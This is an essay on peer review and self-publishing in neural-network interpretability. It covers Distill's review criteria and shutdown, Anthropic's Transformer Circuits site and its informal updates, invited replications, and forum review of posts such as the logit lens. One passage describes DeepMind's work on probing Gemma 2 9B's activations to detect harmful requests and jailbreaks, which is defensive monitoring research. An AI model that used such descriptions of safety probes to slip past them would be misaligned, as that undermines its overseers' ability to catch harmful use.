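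*Curve Detectors* does better under Distill's criteria than on ICML's form, where its claim to significance is uncertain. Distill told reviewers to judge significance in light of an article's length and welcomed short articles with a narrow but valuable scope. A reviewer might object that *Curve Detectors* is long, but not that ten neurons are too few to write about. Distill's worksheet also suits *Zoom In* better than the NeurIPS rules do, since Distill accepted thoughtful conjecture if it was clearly labelled.

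For the worksheet's question about replication, reviewers grade how easy it would be to replicate or falsify the results, and they can give a high grade without trying either. The worksheet lists precise explanations, interactive diagrams, open code and notebooks (documents containing code that readers can run in a browser) as examples of what helps. A notebook is very good for reproducing results, but it doesn't specify what result would count against a paper's interpretation of a figure, and the worksheet has no separate question about that.

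By August 2018, more than 6,000 people had opened one of the notebooks, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them (Distill, 2018). Nobody reported how many of them checked a result, but 6,000 is far more than the handful of people who review a conference paper.

Five of Distill's eleven grades are for communication, whereas presentation is one of four on ICML's form. This reflects the founders' priorities. A sound discovery was therefore not enough for publication, and the editors were open about rejecting good articles that other venues might have published.

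### One article's public record

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) reported that some neurons in CLIP, a network that learns from images and their captions, respond to one concept in several forms. For example, one neuron fires both for pictures of Spider-Man and for the written word "spider". Carter and Olah were among the authors, so this was also the kind of article that Distill needed its conflict-of-interest rules for.

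Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / distillpub/post--multimodal issues and pull requests*, a listing from an index of software projects, shows the order of events in one article's review. Three reviews came first, followed by the authors' response and an editorial decision. Ludwig Schubert, a co-author, then reported that the references had disappeared from the final version, and the issue was closed after four comments.

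Readers added nine further entries, six of them from the same person. Most were suggested corrections to spelling or wording, but one was about a mismatch between a figure's text and its image. All nine were still open more than three years later. Review after publication requires someone to respond to readers, and perhaps nobody was left to do that once Distill went on hiatus, four months after the article appeared.

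Ecosyste.ms lists the titles and status of the entries but not the text of the reviews, so it is better evidence of the procedure than of how much the reviewers improved the article. Distill described how readers could follow an earlier article, on why a common training technique called momentum works, from its first drafts through the exchange with reviewers to later updates. Readers can't do this when a conference publishes only the reviews and the final paper.

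### Publishing the criticism as research

In 2019 Distill tried publishing criticism of a paper as work in its own right. The paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, had first appeared elsewhere. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. The alteration is often too small for people to notice, and many researchers considered the resulting mistakes a kind of fault in the network.

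Ilyas and colleagues argued that the network was often responding to real patterns in the images. They took photographs of dogs, for example, altered them until a network classified them as cats, and labelled them as cats. They trained a new network only on such pictures. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network learned to classify unaltered photographs reasonably well. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help distinguish real cats from real dogs, even though people don't see them.

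Distill invited other researchers to respond and published six comments with the authors' replies. Some commenters ran new experiments. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples and found that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. He concluded that some adversarial examples are just bugs. The authors agreed that he had shown such examples exist, but replied that their argument required only that some adversarial examples contain useful patterns.

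This exchange left readers with a more precise claim than the paper's title suggests. An ordinary reviewer could have made the same objection, but would have had little reason to build the examples, and few people would have seen the result. Discussions like this later led the editors to believe that reviewers work much harder when their comments count as contributions.

It would be difficult to organise a similar discussion for most papers. Researchers were already arguing about this paper, and the editors still had to find commenters and organise the replies. Fewer people would probably have volunteered to comment on an article about ten curve detectors. The discussion also took place after publication, so it could not have replaced the editors' decisions about new submissions.

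### The Circuits thread

In 2018 the editors worried that their standards encouraged authors to hold back results until they were very mature. They wanted more short articles on narrow topics and were looking for ways to support early-stage work. The Circuits thread, a series of linked articles that Distill published between March 2020 and April 2021, partly met both goals.

The thread opened with *Zoom In* and grew to nine articles, most of them about InceptionV1. One was an overview that sorted more than a thousand neurons in the network's early layers into families. Later articles studied some of these families in detail, including the curve detectors and the high-low frequency detectors. A catalogue like the overview is poorly suited to conferences. In a thread, other articles could provide the thorough checks it lacked, and each could present its own finding without arguing again for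 the whole programme.

The articles were short only compared with the whole project. *Three times Distill*, an issue of the machine learning newsletter Dynamically Typed, covered two of them along with the article on multimodal neurons and described all three as "quite long". A more serious limitation is that largely the same team organised the thread and wrote it, so the articles' support for one another was not independent confirmation.

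Distill used the format again for a series on self-organising systems, and the editors allowed existing threads to continue after the hiatus.

### Why the editors stopped

The editors announced a one-year hiatus on 2 July 2021 and later made it indefinite. They had lost hope of winning over conservative institutions and had also changed their minds about why there were so few unusual articles. The founders had assumed that authors lacked somewhere to publish, but the editors now thought the main obstacles were the effort involved and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that individual researchers often lack the time and engineering support, and suggests that authors share and reuse parts of explanations.

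Distill's editors had tried to supply the missing skills themselves. They spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping with diagrams and writing, which was about as much work as writing a short article of their own. They did this unpaid, on top of their regular jobs. Greydanus was grateful for the help and recommended the journal to others, though he was an author whose article had been accepted. He later helped write the announcement of the hiatus.

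The help often came too late, because authors had settled the foundations of an article before they submitted it. It also put editors in an awkward position, since they championed an author for months and then had to accept or reject the article. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered to make them co-authors, which would have been fair but would have meant they could no longer judge the article independently.

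In August 2018 the editors removed mentoring from the review policy, after finding that it could take 20 to 80 hours per article and had made some reviews slow and indecisive. The change helped, but three years later they wrote that each article still required significant work.

Critics saw favouritism when Distill published its editors' own articles, even if somebody else had made the decision. Few people had both the skills and the enthusiasm to write for Distill, and those who did were often editors already or became editors later. The editors defended these articles as one of the good things about the journal, but still left several unpublished to avoid the appearance of corruption.

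By 2021 several volunteers had burned out, which the editors blamed on their unattainable standards and conflicting goals. Review had become slower and more like a typical journal's, and the editors were no longer sure the process was worth authors' time. They also feared that Distill's existence discouraged others from starting something better. They considered handing the journal over, but felt too protective of its character to do so.

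Looking back, Distill credited its influence to four things, none of which requires the power to reject papers: mentoring authors, providing a free template for web articles, encouraging a community, and the excellent articles that people involved in Distill had written.

### The charge that Distill belonged to Google

Outsiders had raised the problem of favouritism years earlier. In June 2018, more than a year after Distill's launch, the publishing executive Kent Anderson attacked the journal in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded. He suspected that Distill was a "house" journal that Google would not admit to owning. Google owned the web domain, and by Anderson's count 21 of the 26 authors worked at Google. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation, but he found no record of it as a separate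 legal entity, and the editors did not answer his email. Distill describes its publisher as a "Working Group" of researchers based mainly in San Francisco, which doesn't settle whether the journal was independent of Google.

Anderson also wrote that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors, but he mistakenly counted authorships instead of people. Only three people were involved. Olah had co-written six articles, Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one, and Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article had appeared. Correcting the figure doesn't help Distill much, since Olah alone had co-written six of the ten items published by then. Anderson's suggestion that Google kept quiet to avoid the legal liabilities of a media company is weaker, because he offered no direct evidence for it.

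Downes, who writes about online education, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies and that people already took Distill seriously. By August 2018, Distill had more than a million readers, and its papers averaged 23 citations each. But a popular journal can still have conflicts of interest, and the editors acknowledged that social ties in a small field kept creating them. That August, they announced a new procedure for finding acting editors.

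Anderson had recommended an editorial board and a management layer to make the journal more legitimate. They might also have relieved the people who were about to burn out.

### Demanding standards and too few editors

Most of Distill's problems would have arisen under any reviewing criteria. Editors who coach an author and then rule on the article have conflicting duties, whatever its subject. If the editors are among the most frequent authors, the journal will look biased even when its decisions are fair. A different reviewer worksheet would not have persuaded conservative universities either.

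Distill required outstanding communication from researchers who mostly lacked the design skills for it, so editors had to either help them or turn down good science. This requirement created much of the editors' mentoring work, and it helps explain why the journal had published only 12 papers by August 2018.

Even so, mentoring 12 papers at 20 to 80 hours each would take only 240 to 960 hours, less than half a year's work for one full-time person. Rejected submissions and ordinary editing would add to the total, but one or two paid editors could probably have handled the work. They would have needed the same rare skills as the volunteers, and someone else would have had to make the final decisions. Distill's prize for clear explanations suffered from a similar shortage of time. It attracted 59 entries, some of them lecture series lasting many hours, and in August 2018 the editors had still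 not chosen a winner.

There is less reason to blame the scientific questions on the worksheet. The editors had many regrets about the journal, but they did not report that reviewers had been unable to judge exploratory articles or had approved unsound ones. Gorton's later study of InceptionV1 filled gaps in the family of curve detectors without overturning the original finding. This evidence is modest, because Distill published few articles, many of them by people the editors knew, and never had to sort thousands of submissions from strangers. Still, it suggests that another journal could keep the scientific questions and require only that the writing be clear.

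The editors instead recommended that authors, with a few exceptions, publish their own work, for example on one-off websites that belong to no single author or institution. Olah began self-publishing later that year, though on a site run by his new employer, Anthropic.

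## The Transformer Circuits thread and its informal updates

Olah's team at Anthropic opened its site, the Transformer Circuits thread, in December 2021. Anthropic publishes its own research there, and no independent editor can reject it. Outside researchers have checked some of the papers more thoroughly than a conference would, sometimes before release, but the authors choose whom to invite. The site's short informal updates get much less checking, and Anthropic asks readers not to treat them as papers.

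### A website instead of a journal

According to the front page of the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the Anthropic team behind the site thinks interpretability research benefits a lot from interactive articles, which it would previously have submitted to Distill. With Distill on hiatus, the team built its own site, following the example of David Ha, who made websites for research projects. The team wanted to find out whether it could reverse-engineer transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, into programs that people can understand.

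The site has formal papers, informal notes, essays (including "Reflections on Qualitative Research"), exercises, rough video talks and descriptions of the team's software. Since May 2023 it has also had collections of short research updates. The authors post some of the papers elsewhere as preprints.

Authors decide how their papers are checked. They usually show drafts to colleagues, and several papers end with a statement of who did what. *Toy Models of Superposition*, for example, credits Chris Olah with suggesting the basic model and Nelson Elhage with running the experiments. Readers can learn from such a statement whom to ask about a result, but not whether anyone else at the company checked it.

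Anthropic also corrects papers after release. The 2022 preprint of the same paper traced the idea of superposition mainly to research on image networks by Olah and others. Readers then pointed out related work it had missed, and the web version now credits Arora and colleagues with the earliest mention the team knows of. A well-read reviewer might have caught the omission before publication.

### The replications of *Toy Models of Superposition*

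*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, is the site's best example of outside checking. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over a combination of neurons. It would explain why some neurons fire for unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so the team trained tiny networks on artificial inputs whose features it had chosen.

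In the smallest case, a network has to pass two features through a single number. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. To recover a feature, it multiplies the sum by that feature's weight again and replaces any negative answer with zero. Weights of 1 and 0 keep one feature and lose the other, while weights of 1 and −1 store one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. The second solution, called superposition, works well if the features rarely appear together, because they cancel out when they do. The team found that networks switch quite abruptly between such solutions as the features become rarer.

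Following Distill's experiment with published discussions, the authors invited comments from researchers with whom they had already discussed early results. The September 2022 version included three comments, and the web version now has seven more. Six of the ten report replications:

| Commentators | When | What they reran | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kshitij Sachan, Redwood Research | At release | Basic results, abrupt switches, one plot of how features are arranged | The switches look quite different with other activation functions |
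| Tom McGrath, DeepMind | At release | Basic results, abrupt switches | An exact solution of the two-feature case |
| Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, OpenAI | At release | Basic results, some plots of arrangement and training | Nothing new, but the results were "surprisingly easy to replicate" |
| Spencer Becker-Kahn, Future of Humanity Institute | Later | Some of the basic graphs | Consistent results in even smaller models |
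| Marius Hobbhahn, University of Tübingen | Later | Basic results, and superposition in individual neurons | Replications of most of a follow-up paper |
| Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer | Later | Several results | A training method that avoids superposition in toy models |

McGrath found a solution in which both weights are about 0.71 and the network recovers each feature as the average of the two. This is a reasonable compromise when both features are important and usually present. The authors replied that they hadn't realised this could be a solution unless the features were correlated. They also thanked the replicators for making them more confident that their results did not come from a bug or a quirk of their code.

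The three groups that had replicated the results by the time of release wrote their own code from the description in an early draft. This is far more than the conference forms require of a reviewer, and two of the groups worked for competing companies. But none of them disputed a central claim, and the authors had picked people they were already talking to. The replications also covered only the toy networks, and the authors acknowledge that their findings about how features are arranged may well not carry over to real networks.

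In a later comment, Fred Zhang, a doctoral student, explained a pattern that the authors had only observed. They had calculated what share of a dimension each feature gets (half each for two features stored as opposites) and noticed that the shares add up to roughly the number of dimensions. Zhang showed that, for well-spread features, these shares match the features' leverage scores, a quantity from linear algebra whose total must equal the number of dimensions.

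Features in the toy networks often arranged themselves into neat geometric shapes, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* calls perhaps the paper's most surprising finding. Tom Henighan and Olah, two of the paper's authors, later qualified this result, commenting that the shapes depend on how many features compete for space and how long training lasts.

Another comment describes a test that the team's ideas could have failed. Li and colleagues had trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and found that they could not read the board state from its activations with a linear method. This counted against the assumption, made throughout the thread, that features are directions. Olah argued that a linear method might work with a different set of features. Neel Nanda then found such a set, in which the model represents pieces as "my colour" and "the opponent's colour"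 rather than black and white. Nanda was an external researcher by then but had worked with Olah at Anthropic, as he discussed on the podcast AXRP (2023).

Anyone with modest computing power can continue these checks. *Toy Models of Superposition - Code Companion* (2024) is an attempt by a reader, who came across the paper in 2023, to replicate every plot in it.

### Outside commentary on the July 2026 paper

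The practice has continued with much larger models, although the checks are harder to do. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They introduced the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is poised to say. For each layer, they measured how small changes to the activations affect the words the model is likely to produce, now or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts.

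The internal representations found this way also seem to carry reasoning steps that the model doesn't write out. When the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model answered that the passage was in French, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The team compares this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

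Anthropic invited three groups to respond to the paper and published their essays in a separate document, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the result a "landmark in consciousness research." They helped develop the theory that inspired the paper, so they have the expertise to judge the result but also an obvious interest in it.

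They also influenced the paper before it came out. In their own copy of the essay, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, during which the paper changed partly in response to their queries. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, as it seems to in people. They also thought a capacity of about 25 concepts was large, since human working memory holds three or four. Later analyses found that the model does settle quite abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, and that the 25 concepts amount to about six coherent ideas. The process was much like a good round of peer review, although Dehaene and Naccache had no power to block publication.

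Anthropic published the second essay, by four researchers on AI consciousness, most of them at the nonprofit Eleos AI Research. They considered the research highly significant but directly challenged the claim in the paper's title, calling the case for a global workspace "not conclusive."

Nanda, who now leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory. He was less sure of the finer details, expected the lens to produce many false positives, and declined to judge the comparison with the brain.

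Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might work out "France" and then "Paris", or it might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the idea of a capital. In Anthropic's experiments, swapping the intermediate step worked much better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers, which suggests that the model works out the country first. But on some of the Qwen prompts that Nanda examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, as the second explanation would predict, though he still thinks that explanation is unlikely.

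Researchers also check each other's work without being invited to. After Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire tried it on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Goodfire published *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* on its own site, where a reader of the original paper could easily miss it.

### Remarks at a lab meeting

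Anthropic opens each collection of updates by asking readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share in a few minutes at a lab meeting. It explains that some items are early versions of work it expects to publish, while others are minor points that will probably never become papers. *Circuits Updates - September 2025* still opened with this request. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something similar in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a series of pieces that it said fell short of its standard for a full paper.

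The label lets authors be unusually frank. In the May 2023 update, the team admitted that it did not really know what a "feature" is, although its whole research agenda depends on the concept. The label also lets authors publish results too small for a paper. The September 2025 update, for instance, returned to an earlier finding that a model uses similar features for the same text in different languages. The team had noticed that the similarity grows with the length of the text, and worried that features unrelated to meaning might explain this. It compared the first and last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs, and found that the last sentences shared more features than the first. Unrelated paragraphs showed the reverse pattern. The team concluded that the model probably develops a fuller understanding as it reads.

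The label is less useful to readers because it covers very different kinds of work. A May 2023 note offered "extremely preliminary" results from a toy model about why a network might use ten or so curve detectors instead of one neuron that encodes the angle. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates - April 2024* includes a detailed recipe for training sparse autoencoders, with a table of results from nine runs, so the two don't warrant equal trust.

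Some authors add a warning of their own, which is much more useful than the general label. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates - January 2024* lists features from an eight-layer language model and compares the descriptions to a biologist's field notes. The authors explain that the list is not a random sample, because they were looking for features relevant to safety, and that they are less confident in it than in the features they had examined for an earlier paper.

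### Dictionary learning, from note to paper

Readers can follow the idea that led to the earlier paper through the updates. *Toy Models of Superposition* had suggested several ways to recover features from superposition, including dictionary learning, which describes each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list called the dictionary. A sparse autoencoder is one way to find such a dictionary.

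Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at another company, Conjecture, tried this before Anthropic published its own results. They recovered the features almost perfectly from artificial data, but their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. According to the forum post *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, several people, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, then replicated the results on artificial data.

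In May 2023 Anthropic announced that it was concentrating on dictionary learning and was building the software for a large study. The team had found some features that looked meaningful, but no evidence that persuaded it these were the "fundamental truth" of a model rather than a convenient way of looking at the model. It also found sparse autoencoders fragile and sensitive to their settings.

The update proposed determining the true number of features by adding up the information needed to store the dictionary and to describe the activations with it. A longer dictionary takes more space but allows shorter descriptions. On artificial data, the best trade-off between storage and accuracy occurred when the dictionary had the correct number of entries. The team wrote that finding such an optimum in a real network would be significant evidence for real features.

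Five months later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Despite the earlier worries, they had used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Readers can browse all the features on the site. The listed authors all worked at Anthropic, and outside comments came later.

The team did not describe in detail what had gone wrong until January 2024. It had started with tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, expecting them to be easier than language models. Anthropic reported that the features often looked meaningful, with several for different ways of drawing each digit, but might just have been clusters of similar images. The team had also hoped to find a sharp bend in the error curve, which would suggest a true number of features, but did not. It eventually gave up and moved to language models.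 The team added that its newer work had also produced interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the true ones.

The history is useful because a successful paper rarely mentions the easier problem its authors failed to solve. Someone who had read only *Towards Monosemanticity* might also have started with the digits.

### Ghost grads and other changes of mind

The January 2024 update also introduced "ghost grads", a fix for a common problem in sparse autoencoders, where many units never fire. In very large autoencoders, these dead units can be more than half the total. Ghost grads add a term to the training objective that pushes dead units towards correcting the autoencoder's current errors. The team found that this left very few dead units but roughly doubled the computation required.

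Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates - March 2024* reported that several of the team's earlier improvements no longer helped much after other changes, including bug fixes. By April the team had stopped using ghost grads because under 1% of its features were dead without them. Anthropic maintains that the earlier techniques improved the training process it used at the time.

The January page now has a notice above the section on ghost grads that the team has changed its views, with a link to the March update. Anthropic put a similar notice on an older update about two other training techniques. Anyone who follows a link to the original therefore sees the correction first, which is better than how most journals handle corrections.

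The team has also questioned its own concepts. In May 2023 it described "attention head superposition", in which a model handles more word patterns than it has attention heads (the parts that move information between words) by spreading the patterns across the heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that in a simpler version of the model, one head predicts as if the pattern's first word were present, and the other cancels the prediction if it isn't. The authors were no longer certain that "superposition" was the best description.

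The July update also made a large correction to a full paper, despite its informal format. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) had found that small networks memorise training sets of up to about 1,000 examples and learn general features from sets of more than about 10,000. They could not explain what happened in between. The team later tried more training settings and found that the middle range was an artefact of poor training. Well-trained networks keep memorising, increasingly in clusters, until the training set reaches about 500,000 examples.

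### What happens to the label in citations

People who cite an update do not reliably pass on the warning. Anthropic's own researchers usually make clear that the source is an update. When Anthropic later tested other groups' designs for sparse autoencoders, it cited the April 2024 update by name for part of its method. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says that "previous papers and updates" discussed the idea briefly, and describes itself as an informal note, but it does not repeat the lab-meeting request.

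Even within the thread, a later update may omit an earlier caveat. The January 2024 update returned to attention superposition and cited the team's previous discussion, but did not repeat the doubt from July. Outside researchers had also taken up the idea, for instance in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*.

Ghost grads spread in much the same way. *A note on ghost grads*, by an outside researcher, opens with a link to the January update and then corrects several implementations that the researcher considered confused. Programmers were evidently treating the update as a published method. This was understandable, since it gave step-by-step instructions and claimed a clear improvement.

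The thread's formal papers have a related problem. Anthropic's suggested citation for *Toy Models of Superposition* lists "Transformer Circuits Thread" as the journal, so in a list of references the paper looks as if an editor had accepted it. Anthropic could easily fix both problems by supplying every item with a citation that includes "self-published" or "preliminary update".

### Speed, closed models and the company's name

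Anthropic's case for the arrangement is strongest for the updates. The team introduced and withdrew the ghost grads technique in less time than ICML takes to review a paper. In the April 2024 update, Henighan argued that working with ideas that may be wrong can be useful, because the mistaken theory that heat is a fluid led to lasting discoveries about engines. Interactive figures also let readers look beyond the authors' chosen examples.

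Anthropic nevertheless has a commercial interest in the results. The July 2026 paper presents its method as a tool for auditing models and describes a training technique that improved a model's behaviour, and both reflect well on a company that sells models. Anthropic publishes some embarrassing findings, but outsiders cannot know what it leaves out.

The team's size also gives its work attention that work by unknown researchers would not get. In an April 2024 update that also advertised jobs, Anthropic estimated that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, 17 of them on its own team. In a field this small, many of the people best qualified to criticise Anthropic's work have worked there or might want to.

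The most serious objection is that other researchers can examine a report's methods but have limited means of repeating its results without access to the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several important measurements in the field, including the July 2026 experiments, come from self-published company reports on closed models. Anthropic has reduced the problem by publishing readouts from open models on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, and Nanda's replication is good evidence that the main finding is not peculiar to Claude. But when Nanda's swaps on Qwen gave a different pattern for some prompts, he could not run the same prompts on Claude's weights to check whether the models really differ.

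## Forum posts and how their readers review them

Researchers who don't work at a company like Anthropic can publish preliminary results on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, or on the AI Alignment Forum, a smaller site for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people want. Nobody has to approve the results first. Readers vote and comment on posts, and they have checked a few well-known ones about as carefully as good conference reviewers would. An ordinary post probably gets little criticism of its methods, though the evidence for that is limited.

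### Accounts, votes and curation

Anyone can open a LessWrong account and write a post, but moderators check new users' first submissions and reject some. Only members can post directly on the Alignment Forum, and their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other users can comment. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a related discussion site, the Alignment Forum officially launched in October 2018. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have developed a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

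Votes largely determine which posts people see. A vote counts for more if the voter has more karma, a score based on other users' votes on their writing. This makes it harder to promote a post with a crowd of new accounts, but it also gives the most influence to people whose views are already popular on the site. Readers can vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it, so a good objection can be prominent even if most readers think it's wrong.

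Moderators also "curate" a few posts, recommending them to all readers. At least a year after publication, users can nominate posts for a yearly review, write assessments of them and vote on which have held up. They nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. The delay lets authors report what came of their work, which conferences don't routinely ask them to do. For instance, one author writes in the Alignment Forum's *Reviews (All Years)* that a paper's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, and that the team abandoned such work a few months later.

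Many authors open with an "epistemic status", a line about how confident they are and how much work went into the post. This can be more informative than the request Anthropic prints above all its updates, which is to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting. However, authors choose the wording of their epistemic status, and nobody checks it.

LessWrong's moderators published a policy on machine-written text in March 2025. It let authors use AI to help them write, but asked them to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. Moderators can't see how long an author spent, so they have to judge by the text.

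### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger who goes by nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong. The post described the logit lens, which researchers still use as a simple way to look inside a language model.

A model such as GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each position in the text as a list of 1,600 numbers. Each of its 48 layers changes this list. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a table of weights to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. nostalgebraist applied this last step to the lists produced by earlier layers, which the model itself never does.

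The results were surprisingly readable. Very early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and by the middle of the network the eventual answer was usually among the top candidates. For example, when the text introduced GPT-3 with the word "an", the intermediate guesses for the next word included "enormous" and "massive".

nostalgebraist also made a stronger claim, that the model discards its input almost immediately. The evidence was a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities for each token and averages it using the first set of probabilities. By this measure, the first layer's output was already much more like the final prediction than like the input. This was puzzling because GPT-2 can copy a rare word such as "plasma" from earlier in a text, so it must keep some record of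 it.

The commenter Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance. It can differ between A to B and B to A, so a plot of it doesn't show how far the model has travelled. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input instead of the output. nostalgebraist did so and added the plots to the post. There was still a jump after the input, but it was far smaller. The original token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, and the model preserved "plasma" strikingly well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare words available for copying, but noted that this didn't explain why the pieces of "GPT" were preserved less well.

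This is an example of very good review, because the commenters found a flaw in the interpretation and proposed a specific analysis, and readers can now see the result in the post. Another commenter doubted whether GPT-2 uses the same table of weights at the start and end of the model, and nostalgebraist settled the question by pointing to the relevant lines of OpenAI's code.

One comment in the discussion also suggested that models work with a very large set of nearly perpendicular directions, many more than they have dimensions. Anthropic's researchers explored a similar idea, superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* two years later. The idea deserved a wider audience, but few people studying superposition would have thought to look for it in the comments on a post about next-word predictions.

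### Later tests of the lens

A later commenter noticed that the technique wasn't entirely new. A paper on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, had used essentially the same method a few months before the post. The Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, still presents the post in its teaching material as the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model, which is defensible because BERT works differently. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, part of a course on interpretability, lists the post as required reading.

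A more important correction concerned which models the lens works on. The original post had explained that the method could easily fail, because a model could rotate its internal numbers between layers and still perform the same computation, but the last step would then produce nonsense. In 2021 nostalgebraist released a second notebook applying the lens to other models. The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 models of various sizes but was almost useless on GPT-Neo, a similar model from another group. nostalgebraist also tried a modified last step, which helped a great deal with some models.

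*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) is a formal paper that presents the correction. The researchers found the logit lens unreliable on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Even where it seemed to work, they argued, its output was hard to interpret because different layers may represent the same feature differently. So they trained a small translation step for each layer, to be applied before the model's own last step. On one GPT-Neo model, this tuned version produced readable output before layer 21, where the logit lens produced none.

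Readers who followed the post's updates knew about the problem roughly two years before the paper came out, but someone who had read only the 2020 version could easily have trusted the lens on a model where it was unreliable. The notebooks also need maintenance. Years later, a reader reported that changes to a standard software library were affecting one of them.

### DeepMind's negative result

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced on the forum that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had no list of true features to check against, so they asked whether autoencoders helped with a practical task.

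The task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. Some requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's safety training. The usual tool is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight the activations in one layer so that their sum indicates whether a request is harmful. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few of an autoencoder's features. They expected these restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar requests because they would be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

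The training set had 4,046 prompts. The hard test had 3,850, from different datasets and with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
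| Probe on one autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training set | Below the linear probe |
| Probe on about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The restricted probes therefore failed where the team had expected them to help. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on activations rebuilt from an original autoencoder's features, performance fell by 0.048 on the hard test but by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts.

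The autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe as well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biased the comparison against autoencoders, though they think simpler methods could also have found the clues.

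In the most substantial criticism, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, so the result was as much evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general as about autoencoders. Nanda replied for the DeepMind team that the decision was also based on other failed applications and on known faults in autoencoders. He maintained that the large gap still counted against autoencoders, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoders had failed to find it.

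Marks was right that the experiment didn't test how well autoencoders recover a model's features. Smith and colleagues had conceded something similar in the post, writing that they were now less sure that even an ideal autoencoder should win. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests recovery more directly, on artificial data with known features, and three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of those features.

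Much of this exchange took place on the social network X, and Marks copied it into the comments. He admitted that he had been leaving his views on better tasks in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages", so readers would have missed an informed debate if he hadn't posted it there. Other comments were less useful. One reader criticized a proposed change to the training method, then noticed that the post's conclusion already addressed the objection, and another mostly advertised their own project.

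### Why it wasn't a paper

Smith and colleagues wrote that the material wasn't a good fit for a paper. The post combined the experiment with a change in strategy, tips on training autoencoders for chat models and a new way to discourage features that fire too often. It was also unfinished, with reminders to add links still in the text. In reply to a critic of the training method, one of the team said they would probably have tested it more if they were continuing with autoencoders, but thought it better to release the idea than not.

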